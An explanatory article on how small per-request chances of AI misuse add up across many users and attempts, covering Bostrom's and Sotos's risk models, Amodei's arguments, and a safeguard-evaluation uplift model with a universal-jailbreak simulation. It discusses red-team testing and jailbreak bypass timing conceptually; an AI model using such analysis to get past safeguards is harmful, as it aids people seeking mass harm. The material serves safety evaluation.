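# How small chances of AI misuse add up across millions of users and repeated attempts

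## How small chances add up across users and attempts

Misuse of an AI system means deliberately using it to cause serious harm to others, for instance by getting instructions for a poison or help with breaking into a hospital's computers. Companies that run AI systems try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which include training a system to refuse harmful requests, filters, account monitoring, and bans. No safeguard works every time, so developers often describe safeguards by a rate, such as the share of harmful test requests that a system refuses. How often safeguards fail depends on both this rate and the number of harmful requests people make. A system that refuses 99.99% of harmful requests will fail about once a day if people make ten thousand of them a day, and about a hundred times a day if they make a million.

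A try is one harmful request to an AI system. A misuse project is one person's sustained effort to cause a particular harm, which may include one try or hundreds. Uplift is how much access to the system increases a person's chance of causing harm. It can be close to zero even when a try gets past the safeguards, because the answer may be wrong or the person could have found it in a library. In the arithmetic below, a success is a try that gets past the safeguards.

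### Where a small chance comes from

Chatbots usually vary their answers to the same request because they choose their words partly at random. A chatbot can refuse a request ninety-nine times and answer it in full the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, measured the probability that an answer to a given query shows a particular behaviour, which they called the query's elicitation probability. The simplest way to estimate it is to send the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. Many queries, including some that the model refused most of the time, had an elicitation probability below 1% but above zero.

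The chance of success also varies with wording. Two people who want the same thing will ask for it differently, and one phrasing may be a thousand times more likely to succeed than the other. A single figure for the chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore an average over phrasings and people as well as over the system's own randomness.

### The expected number of successes

Suppose that people make N tries, and that each has its own chance of success: p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. Score each try 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average score of a try is then just its chance of success, because it scores 1 that fraction of the time and nothing otherwise. The number of successes is the sum of all the scores, and the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. So:

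expected number of successes = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

If each of N attempts has the same chance p of succeeding, the expected number of successes is Np. This holds whether or not the attempts affect one another, so successes may cluster or be spread evenly over the year without changing the long-run average.

### The chance of at least one success

People often confuse the expected number with a different quantity, the probability that the number of successes is not zero. The easiest way to this second quantity is through its opposite, the probability that every try fails. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of any other, then the probabilities of failure multiply, and all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence:

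chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This formula holds only if the chances are equal and the tries are independent. If the tries are independent but their chances differ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Jones and colleagues use this version and call the result the aggregate risk. For the same average chance, unequal chances make at least one success somewhat more likely than equal ones do, but the difference is negligible if every chance is small. It becomes large only when a few tries have a high chance of success.

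Dropping the assumption that tries are independent is more serious, as an example with two tries shows. If each has a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.2 however the tries are related. But the chance of at least one success is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if they are independent, 10% if they always succeed or fail together, and 20% if they never both succeed.

Two shortcuts save work when N is large. For small p, the quantity (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np), where e is the constant 2.718…, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. That gives:

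chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

With a million tries at one in a million each, the exact and approximate answers differ by less than one part in a million. With ten tries at 10% each, the exact answer is 65% and the approximate one is 63%. The approximation still requires the tries to be independent, but the other shortcut, called the union bound, works even when they aren't. The chance of at least one success can never exceed the expected number of successes, Np. This bound is useless once Np passes 1, since no probability exceeds 100%, but when Np is small it is a safe and close estimate.

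The table applies all this to a chance of one in a million per try.

| Tries (N) | Expected number of successes (Np) | Chance of at least one, if independent | Upper bound without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 100% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% | 100% |

In the middle row, a one-in-a-million event has a million opportunities, so it happens once on average. There is a 37% chance that it never happens, a 37% chance that it happens exactly once, and a 26% chance that it happens two or more times. People misjudge this case most often because they assume the event must happen.

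Further down the table, between ten million tries and a billion, the expected number of successes grows a hundredfold, while the chance of at least one hardly changes because it is already close to 100%. If a developer facing a billion tries makes its safeguards ten times better, so that p falls to one in ten million, the expected number of successes drops from 1,000 to 100, but the chance of at least one stays at practically 100%. The improvement can therefore look large or worthless depending on which quantity one reports, and the sensible choice depends on the harm. For fraud, the expected number is the natural measure, because the hundredth case does about as much damage as the first. If even one instance would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters more, but keeping it low is very demanding. To guarantee with the union bound that it stays below 1% over a billion tries,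 a developer needs an average chance per try of less than one in a hundred billion.

Jones and colleagues estimated how small chances add up in actual models. They took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, had an AI system write many queries about each, and calculated the chance that at least one answer in a simulated deployment of up to 500,000 queries would match a particular harmful output. That chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the output. The simulation sampled each answer independently, while real people's attempts may not be independent. Still, the result confirms that working models have these small chances, and that there are enough of them to add up.

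### Users and messages at present

At the end of July 2026, CTV News reported that OpenAI, which makes the largest chatbot, ChatGPT, had 900 million weekly users in late February and had just announced more than a billion active users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include users of its other products. In November, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave the same figure for ChatGPT itself, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

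Figures for messages are older. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, put the volume at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. Its exact daily count for the consumer plans was 2.6 billion in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. OpenAI still gave a figure of about 18 billion a week in October 2025. The July figures work out to roughly 26 messages per user per week, and if that ratio has held, 1.2 billion users now send about 31 billion a week. The true figure may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

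On a service this large, even a tiny percentage of users or messages is a large number. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo (2025), in *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges*, calculated that this came to 1.8 million messages and about 560,000 people a week. These figures concern people in distress, not misuse, so they are relevant here only as an illustration of scale.

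N in the formulas is the number of tries, so it should not be set to 18 billion or 31 billion. Nearly all messages are about homework, recipes, emails and the like. If a safeguard fails on 0.01% of harmful requests, that rate applies only to harmful requests. To estimate N, we still need the share of messages that are tries. The published studies of ordinary use are a poor source for it, because both Chatterji and colleagues and OpenAI left banned accounts out of their samples, and many of the tries probably came from those accounts.

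The chance that some misuse succeeds depends heavily on the share of messages that attempt it. At 18 billion messages a week, an illustrative share of one in a million would mean 18,000 attempts a week. Safeguards that stop 99.99% of attempts would let through 1.8 of these on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a given week is 83%. If only one message in a hundred million were an attempt, there would be 180 attempts a week, and the chance of at least one success would be just under 2% in a week and about 61% over a year. In either case, practically everyone using the service could be behaving well.

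### What the formulas leave open

People disagree mostly about the inputs to this mathematics, not the mathematics itself, starting with whose chance p represents. An average of 0.01% per try could mean that every misuser has about that chance, or that one try in a thousand comes from somebody skilled, with a 10% chance, and the rest are hopeless. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases. But in the first case the risk grows with the number of people who try, while in the second a company could remove nearly all of it by finding and banning a small group. N is ambiguous too. A million tries can come from a million people who each ask once, or from a thousand people who each ask a thousand times. People who ask repeatedly may learn something from every refusal, in which case their chance of success isn't fixed.

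The attempts may also not be independent, since a way around the safeguards that someone posts online raises many people's chances on the same day. Without independence, the individual chances show only that the chance of at least one success is between the largest single chance and the sum of them all. For a million attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each, that range runs from one in a million to certainty. The 63% in the table therefore depends as much on the assumption of independence as on the individual chances.

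The total also depends on what counts as a success. Testers usually count harmful answers, because they can observe those directly. Someone who thinks that most such answers give little uplift would instead count the harms that would not have happened without the AI system, which can make the total far smaller. If one harmful answer in ten thousand leads to such a harm, the 1.8 successes a week in the example above become roughly one harm in a century. Someone who runs the safeguards might object to counting individual attempts at all, because a person who makes five hundred of them gives the company five hundred opportunities to notice and close the account.

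## The case that rare misuse becomes likely at large scale

A common argument for worrying about misuse is based on the number of people who could cause harm, rather than the number of requests. If one person can cause a disaster, a tiny share of willing people is enough once the ability is widespread. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button" of a doomsday machine and warned that one person's irrational act, or even one mistake, could kill everyone. The argument doesn't depend on identifying the dangerous person or showing that people have become more violent. It does require some idea of how many people have the ability and how likely each of them is to use it, and both are hard to find out.

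### People whom nothing deters

The best-known version of this argument is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could ban the research, but somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it, and nobody could get rid of all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks that hundreds of people would then each destroy at least one city, motivated by hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or, in a few cases, curiosity.

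Bostrom argues that people vary so much that some small fraction would take any action, however self-defeating. He calls those who would destroy civilization even if it seriously harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment don't stop them, because they already accept that harm. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He bases this figure on his judgement of human nature rather than on measurement.

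The residual, meaning the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, is dangerous only if some of them have the means. In the nuclear example they all do, since everyone can get a battery. Bostrom also considers weapons that are harder to make. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after one release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. So a weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilization if a single use does enough damage. The argument also assumes that the police cannot watch people closely enough to catch them while they prepare. Bostrom leaves open whether any future technology will meet these conditions.

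Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want destruction would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a disaster would take. Suppose there are 8,000 such people, and the number needed is equally likely to fall between one and two, between two and four, and so on up to between 4,000 and 8,000. There are about 13 of these doublings, and cutting the group to 4,000 prevents the disaster only if the number needed falls in the last one, which has a chance of about 8%. Bostrom accepts that screening job applicants could make a real difference while only a small group has the means, such as the staff of a certain kind of laboratory.

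### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, put a similar argument into a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018). Sotos was trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, and suggested that civilizations tend to destroy themselves once they learn to engineer living things. The formula has two inputs. E is the number of entities (people, groups or states) that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that each one uses it in a given year. Sotos assumes that P is the same for every entity, that E and P don't change over time, that the entities act independently, and that the first use always ends civilization.

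As with repeated tries, the probabilities that nothing happens multiply, here over E entities and y years:

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

C(y) is the chance that civilization survives for y years. The exponent Ey counts entity-years, so 1,000 people over ten years carry the same risk as 10,000 people over one year. To find the median survival time, set C(y) to one half and take natural logarithms of both sides:

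Ey × ln(1 − P) = ln(0.5) ≈ −0.693

The same approximation as before, ln(1 − P) ≈ −P, then gives:

median survival time ≈ 0.7/(EP)

Half of all civilizations with this E and P would be gone by then. The average survival time is somewhat longer, 1/(EP), because a few civilizations last for a very long time. Both times depend only on the product of E and P, so a tenfold rise in the number of capable people shortens them as much as a tenfold rise in each person's willingness to act.

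Sotos puts E at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median survival time of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of ending it must be no more than 0.035%. Biotechnology could make E far larger. To estimate roughly how large, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for scientific papers on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. The search found 585,004 papers with about 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers, and these people might be able to exploit a civilization-ending genetic technique if someone discovered one.

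Suppose E is 180,000 and P is one in ten million. The expected number of uses is then 0.018 a year, or one every 56 years, and the median survival time is 0.7/0.018, or about 39 years. The table shows how quickly this result changes.

| Yearly chance per person (P) | Median survival if E = 10,000 | If E = 180,000 | If E = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 years | 5 months | under a month |
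| 1 in 1 million | 70 years | 4 years | 8 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 700 years | 39 years | 7 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 7,000 years | 390 years | 70 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 70,000 years | 3,900 years | 700 years |

Sotos's conclusion that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about P, holds for only part of the table. If P is one in a billion and E stays near 10,000, the same derivation gives a median survival time of tens of thousands of years.

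Sotos points out, however, that the median is a poor basis for planning, since few people would wait for a 50% chance of ruin before acting. With a median of 39 years, the risk reaches 5% in just under three years (about a fourteenth of the median) and 1% in about seven months (about a seventieth). Sotos also describes a future in which a million hospital workers routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. Keeping the risk below 1% for ten years would then require P to be less than one in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature.

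Bostrom's one in a million is a share of people, while P is a chance per year, so his figure cannot be used as P alongside this estimate of E. If one in a million of the 180,000 researchers belonged to the residual, the expected number of such researchers would be 0.18, and there would most likely be none at any given moment. The law of large numbers supports Bostrom's argument much more strongly when billions of people have access than when the ability stays within a single profession.

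### From biotechnology to AI

AI could spread the ability beyond that profession. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same reasoning to argue that if many people have tools that can cause a catastrophe, it might take only one of them to cause it. In Sotos's terms, a system that could guide an untrained person through an attack would add to E everyone who had lacked only the skill. If E rose from 180,000 to 1.8 million and P stayed at one in ten million, which is the simplest assumption, the median would fall from 39 years to about four.

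Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a worse outcome, in which P rises along with E. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argues that the people now able to release a plague are mostly unlikely to want to, because they tend to be highly educated and disciplined, with promising careers and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but usually lacks the skill. An AI system that supplied the skill would add people to E who are more dangerous, on average, than those already there.

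When some people are more likely to act than others, the expected number of uses a year is the sum of their individual chances rather than EP. Suppose again that E grows from 180,000 to 1.8 million, but that each newcomer is ten times as likely to act as an existing expert. The expected number of uses rises from 0.018 a year to about 1.6, and the median wait for the first use falls to roughly five months. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why Amodei worries more about who gains the ability than about how many people do.

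Amodei anticipates the objection that ability and motive may go together, since many known terrorists were fairly well educated. He replies that this pattern would be expected if attacks were hard, because only capable people could succeed at them. School shootings take little skill, and many of the people who commit them are unskilled.

Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He also believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process. If some attacks fail, the expected number of successful attacks is EP times the chance that an attack works, so doubling that chance halves the median even if E does not grow.

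Safeguards reduce this risk. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users belonged to Bostrom's residual, that would be about 1,200 people. Safeguards that stopped 99.9% of them would leave about one person, who would still have to carry out the attack. Blocking 99.9% of harmful requests might stop a smaller share of people, because each person can make many requests.

Amodei argues that small chances, "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", amount to a serious risk of a biological attack that could kill millions, though he would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible. Bostrom and Sotos make the same argument with a longer horizon and a higher threshold for disaster. Sotos's model also covers Amodei's version, because it applies to any outcome that a single use is enough to cause.

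### How little anyone knows about P

P is the weakest part of the argument because nobody has measured it. Sotos uses example values of P instead of estimating it from data. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed out that researchers on human extinction had concentrated on dangerous technologies and written little about who might use them.

Capable people do sometimes carry out attacks. Amodei mentions Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Given these cases, it is hard to maintain that P is zero for attacks of that size, but they provide much less evidence about the chance that someone would try to end civilization.

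Years without a catastrophe don't establish that P is very low either. Suppose that 180,000 people had possessed the means to end civilization for ten years and nobody had used it. If P were one in ten million, the chance of this happening would be 84%. If P were one in a billion, it would be 99.8%. Ten years without use is likely in both cases, but the median survival time is 39 years in the first and 3,900 in the second. The actual record is even weaker evidence, because those researchers did not have a civilization-ending technique to use.

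The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could carry out a biological attack with an AI system's help may not want to. The attack might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people might never finish. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and some ideological terrorists are very patient. The kinds of killing that are common also change. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shooters have since become more common, though no new technology explains the shift. These are good reasons not to count on P staying low, but they don't establish whether P is one in a million or one in a billion.

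Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, accept Bostrom's premise about individuals. With about eight billion people alive, they think it almost certain that at least a handful would want to exterminate humanity. They are more sceptical that such people could succeed, because at present an individual would find it much harder than a group would. A group's members generally need to share the aim, and few ideologies could unite people around ending the world. They conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing harm on that scale is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. If they are right, Sotos's E should count suitable groups rather than researchers, which would make it far smaller. Their objection is weaker to the extent that an AI system can do the work for which an individual would otherwise need a group.

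### Authors are not attackers

The PubMed count probably overestimates E. Someone who has written five papers on genetic techniques can't necessarily build a weapon, and Sotos says that the number of people actually engineering artificial organisms is "certainly far smaller". Sotos's definition of E is also stricter than the count, because it includes only entities that can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale.

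The biologist Kevin Esvelt tried a narrower count in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, his 2021 testimony to the US Congress. He started with the roughly two million people who had earned doctorates in the relevant sciences over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had the right laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough to assemble a virus. That leaves 5,000 people, though a similar number of technicians and students may have the same skills. In an interview with Asterisk, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, Esvelt gave a higher figure of at least 30,000 people for influenza viruses. With P at one in ten million, Sotos's formula gives a median of 1,400 years for 5,000 people and about 230 years for 30,000.

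These counts measure only skill, but an attacker would also need to know of a virus that would cause a new pandemic. Esvelt testified that, as far as anyone knew, no actor had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon because no such virus had been identified. Esvelt expected thousands of people to gain access soon after scientists identified one. In this case, a single discovery could raise E from zero to thousands, and a formula with a constant E misses both the safe years before the discovery and the sudden jump after it.

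Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies*, object to the constant E for a related reason. They argue that technology keeps getting cheaper and so reaches more people every year. Sotos had considered this and gave a correction. If E grows at a continuous yearly rate r, a median of m years under constant E becomes ln(1 + rm)/r. Growth of 2% a year shortens a median of 39 years to 29. If E doubled every two years, the median would be about eight years. P would then matter less than it appears to in the table, since a value ten times smaller would lengthen the median only from eight years to 14. However, E cannot keep doubling for long because the number of people is limited.

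The economist Robin Hanson doubts that E is growing in this way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's paper of the same name, he wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, but the attacks he mentions include state-sponsored espionage, which is not the work of a disturbed loner.

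It also matters how many difficult steps an attack involves. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled actors of very unequal power who must complete a chain of steps. They found that a biological attack is likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If a weak actor succeeds at each step half the time and a strong one 90% of the time, their chances of completing ten steps are about 0.1% and 35%, so it takes more than 350 weak actors to equal one strong one. With only two steps, the chances are 25% and 81%, so four weak actors more than equal one strong one. Counting potential attackers therefore exaggerates the danger when an attack takes many steps, but an AI system that removed steps could make the number of weak actors matter more.

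### Whether defence can keep up

Defence can lower E, because a weapon that society can reliably stop no longer counts as a means of ending civilization. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (GCSP, 2022) proposes delaying the misuse of dangerous agents while building systems that detect new threats and prevent nearly all infections. One might go further and argue that society will eventually develop a defence against any weapon, so E cannot stay above zero for long.

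Sotos has several replies to this. There may be many possible attacks, each needing its own defence, like the unpatched software flaws that hackers collect. If a million attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, the danger could last a million years. For a defence to work, somebody must detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, and make and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease takes hold, and governments must make the right decisions along the way. Some attacks may have no possible defence. Others might not need to be very deadly, because disrupting the systems that a crowded world depends on could be enough. If E and P are both large, the end comes too soon for defence to matter. With 1,000 entities and a yearly chance of one in a thousand each, the median time to the end is about eight months.

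Amodei agrees that defence against biological attack is at a disadvantage, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment have to be organized. He sees at least some hope that defence can keep up with cyberattacks.

Sotos admits that these replies are speculative. They are also aimed at the idea that defence will remove the danger entirely, which matters most for whether a civilization can last for millions of years. Even a partial defence would help a great deal over the next few decades. If it stopped nine-tenths of the possible attackers, the 39-year median would become 390 years.

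## The case that a few determined users carry most of the risk

The total risk from misuse is the sum of each user's chance of causing harm, and for nearly everyone that chance is zero. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, a hundred of whom are working on something dangerous. If another billion people join for help with essays and recipes, the average chance per user halves and the total stays the same. The total would double only if the newcomers included dangerous people in the same proportion as before, so multiplying the old average by the new number of users would overstate the risk. A better estimate would start from the number of determined users, who intend harm and keep trying after refusals, and from how long they persist.

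Estimates of misuse risk can differ greatly depending on whether they count exchanges or people, as a lapse at Anthropic shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's platforms for collecting human feedback ran without the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. If each exchange had a one-in-a-million chance of successful misuse, we would expect 133 successes. But if one person in a million wants to cause mass death, the expected number of such people among the 50,000 is only 0.05. That number could be too low, since somebody looking for an unfiltered model might apply for the work, and many of the vendors who vetted the contractors could not have screened out even attackers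 with basic technical training. Either way, the risk depended much more on who the contractors were than on how many messages they sent.

### The uplift model

Developers already test their safeguards, but they also need to know what test result would be good enough for a given level of risk, as *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the institute and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, among others, sets out a way to estimate risk from the number of misuse projects and the time people spend on them. It measures safeguards by how much time they add to a misuser's work, and then considers how many people would be willing to spend that time.

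The misusers in the model are novices, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A misuse project counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The calculation starts with a test of the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to one kind of harm. Hired testers, known as a red team, try to get the protected system to fulfil them, and the developer records how many each tester has succeeded with after a given amount of time. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the system would give without safeguards. When a tester would have been banned, the developer adds time to that tester's total instead of enforcing the ban. The added time is based on how long a separate team needed to get around a ban. The result is an estimate of how much time the safeguards add for a person who wants a given number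 of answers.

The model combines this estimate with six other inputs, which come from expert judgement and from tests of what the AI system can do:

- a is the expected number of misuse projects in a year.
- f(t) is the distribution of time that people will spend on a project before they stop.
- p_none(t) is the chance that a project succeeds after time t if nobody has the AI system.
- p_pre(t) is the same chance if people have the system without any safeguards.
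- Q is the number of harmful requests a person makes per day when the system refuses nothing.
- D is the average damage from a successful project.
- E(r) is the time lost to safeguards in getting r requests fulfilled, as estimated from the red team.

The risk without the AI system is then:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral gives the average chance that a project succeeds, weighting the chance of success at each project length by the share of projects that last that long. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage.

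The risk with the safeguarded system has the same form, with a different curve for the chance of success:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift from releasing the system is the difference, R_post − R_none. (The formula for R_none printed in the paper contains p_pre, but the paper's definitions call for p_none. With p_pre, a safeguarded system would appear to add no risk at all, or even to reduce it.)

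The remaining step is to find p_post. A person who wants r answers would need r/Q days without safeguards, and needs r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that the person ends up equally far along in both cases:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, suppose a project needs 90 answers and the person makes three requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the person has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would have had after 30 days without them. Anyone who gives up before then has made less progress. E(r) also varies because some people get past safeguards faster than others, so a full calculation averages over it too.

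### Short and long projects

An example with invented numbers shows why the distribution of time matters. Suppose people start 100 misuse projects in a year. Ninety-five last a month and have a 0.1% chance of success each, and five last a year and have a 5% chance each. The developer then adds safeguards that stop all the short projects and lower each long project's chance of success to 4%.

| Projects | Chance each, no safeguards | Expected successes | Chance each, with safeguards | Expected successes |
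|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 lasting a month | 0.1% | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 lasting a year | 5% | 0.25 | 4% | 0.20 |
| All 100 | 0.345% on average | 0.345 | 0.2% on average | 0.20 |

Without safeguards, the five long projects account for about 72% of the expected successes. The safeguards stop 95% of all projects, but they reduce the expected number of successes by only about 42%. Reporting the 95% figure alone would be accurate but would mislead most readers about how much safer the system had become.

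The reduction in uplift is larger. Suppose that without the AI system each long project would have a 2% chance of success and the short ones none, which comes to 0.1 expected successes. That risk would remain even if the developer withdrew the system. The unprotected system adds 0.245 expected successes and the protected one adds 0.1, so the safeguards remove about 59% of the uplift.

A safeguard that imposes a single delay would stop the short projects but hardly affect the long ones. Suppose getting past the safeguards takes seven weeks the first time and no time after that. A one-month project would end before it got any help. A year-long project would still have about 10.4 months of useful work left. A smooth curve through the two chances without safeguards is p(t) = 0.1% × t^1.57, with t in months, and it gives a chance of 4% at 10.4 months.

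Suppose instead that the safeguards double the time needed to get each answer. No project stops, but each makes only half as much progress, which on this curve cuts its chance of success by about two-thirds. The expected number of successes falls from 0.345 to 0.116. Slowing everybody down reduces the risk more than stopping 95 of the 100 projects, because the total delay keeps growing for people who persist.

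This is one reason developers worry about universal jailbreaks, bypasses that work on nearly any harmful request. Somebody who has one needs to do the work of evading safeguards only once. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that tries to make users repeat that work by updating its safeguards every 24 hours using the bypasses it has discovered. In their model, a ban only delays the user, though a year-long project gives the developer more chances to impose one.

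### How long people persist

The five long projects carry most of the risk in the example only because each is 50 times as likely to succeed as a short one. There are 19 short projects for every long one, so if a long project were less than 19 times as likely to succeed, the long ones would carry less than half the risk. Whether a few people carry most of the risk in practice therefore depends on how quickly people give up and how much extra time helps them.

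Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how long lone attackers who want to start an epidemic would keep trying. Of those who put in at least a month of effort, Righetti expects 32% to last three months, 16% to last six, 8% to last a year and 4% to last two years. The evidence includes past bomb plots and biological crimes, a survey of forecasters, and, as a rough check, studies of how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. This evidence leaves a lot of room for error, and Righetti's range for the share who last a year is 2% to 30%.

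In these estimates, about 1/t of the people last for t months. The share who give up between month t and month 2t is 1/t − 1/(2t), or 1/(2t), which halves each time t doubles. If doubling the time doubles the chance of success, the people who stop between three and six months contribute as many successes as those who stop between six and twelve. Longer projects contribute more if the chance more than doubles, and less if it increases by a smaller factor.

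*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the source of some of these figures, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. Righetti reports that the median respondent gave someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering a 0.8% chance of making a known virus in a laboratory after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Combining these estimates with how long people persist, Righetti found that those who invest at least a year account for 63% of the predicted successes, and those who invest at least six months for 85%. This supports the view that a few people carry most of the risk, although the respondents' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude and covered only the laboratory work.

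A more capable AI system could spread the risk across more people. Righetti considers a future system that raises the share of such people who can succeed within three months from 1% to 11%. Suppose that everyone who lasts three months then has the same 11% chance and gains nothing by continuing. The 32% who reach three months include the 8% who last a year, so those who last a year would account for only a quarter of the successes. The large group who would have given up after three to six months would matter much more. Safeguards that work by delay have the opposite effect, because they make a quick project slow again and leave the risk with the most patient people.

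The risk is also concentrated among people with more skill. Righetti put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35% for the world's roughly 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could afford the equipment, and at 0.1% for about 20 million people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. In the scenario with the more capable system, Righetti assumed that the system would also double the biologists' laboratory success rate, from 20% to 40%. The uplift model covers only novices, so it leaves out these biologists. A developer who used the model would need a separate argument that its system doesn't help experts much.

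### When a bypass becomes public

Safeguards that pass a test before release can fail later, when many more people are looking for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears after release and the safeguards stop working completely. Anthropic examined publicly known universal jailbreaks in its risk report from early 2026.

In the simulation, novices begin projects at random times and work on them for varying lengths of time. Before the jailbreak appears, their chances of success grow along the slower curve, p_post. Afterwards, each person continues along the faster curve, p_pre, from the point that matches the progress they have already made. For example, someone who has made two months' worth of unsafeguarded progress in six months continues as if they were starting their third month without safeguards. The program adds up the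 chances of success of projects ending each day and converts the total to a yearly rate.

With the example inputs, the risk passed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. It took that long because even an unhindered novice needs time to finish a project, and most people already working on one when the jailbreak appears have not got far. Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer keep testing its safeguards after release and fix any problem within a month of finding it, by restricting access if necessary. With these inputs, a month is fast enough if the developer finds the jailbreak within about two months after it appears.

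The three-month figure depends on inputs that Clymer and colleagues chose for illustration, so another kind of harm could give a very different figure. The published outline of the program also appears to count twice the progress each person made before the jailbreak. If the program does too, it overstates the risk just after the jailbreak, and the true delay for these inputs would be longer.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak removes all safeguards, which is deliberately pessimistic. In a 2026 proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic noted that some unlock only minor bad behaviour, while others unlock a wide range of harmful outputs. Another assumption is that a person's future progress depends only on their current chance of success and the AI system they have. This is harder to defend, because two people with the same chance may have reached it in different ways, and one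 may be stuck on the exact question the jailbreak answers.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak doesn't cause more people to start projects, though news of it might well do so. But if the harm takes months of work, newcomers add little to the risk in the first few weeks, so the assumption matters less for a developer who responds within a month. People who gave up earlier and return with most of the work done would be a bigger problem.

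### The model's assumptions

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions behind its formulas and accept that some are false. But they argue that a developer can make every assumption conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

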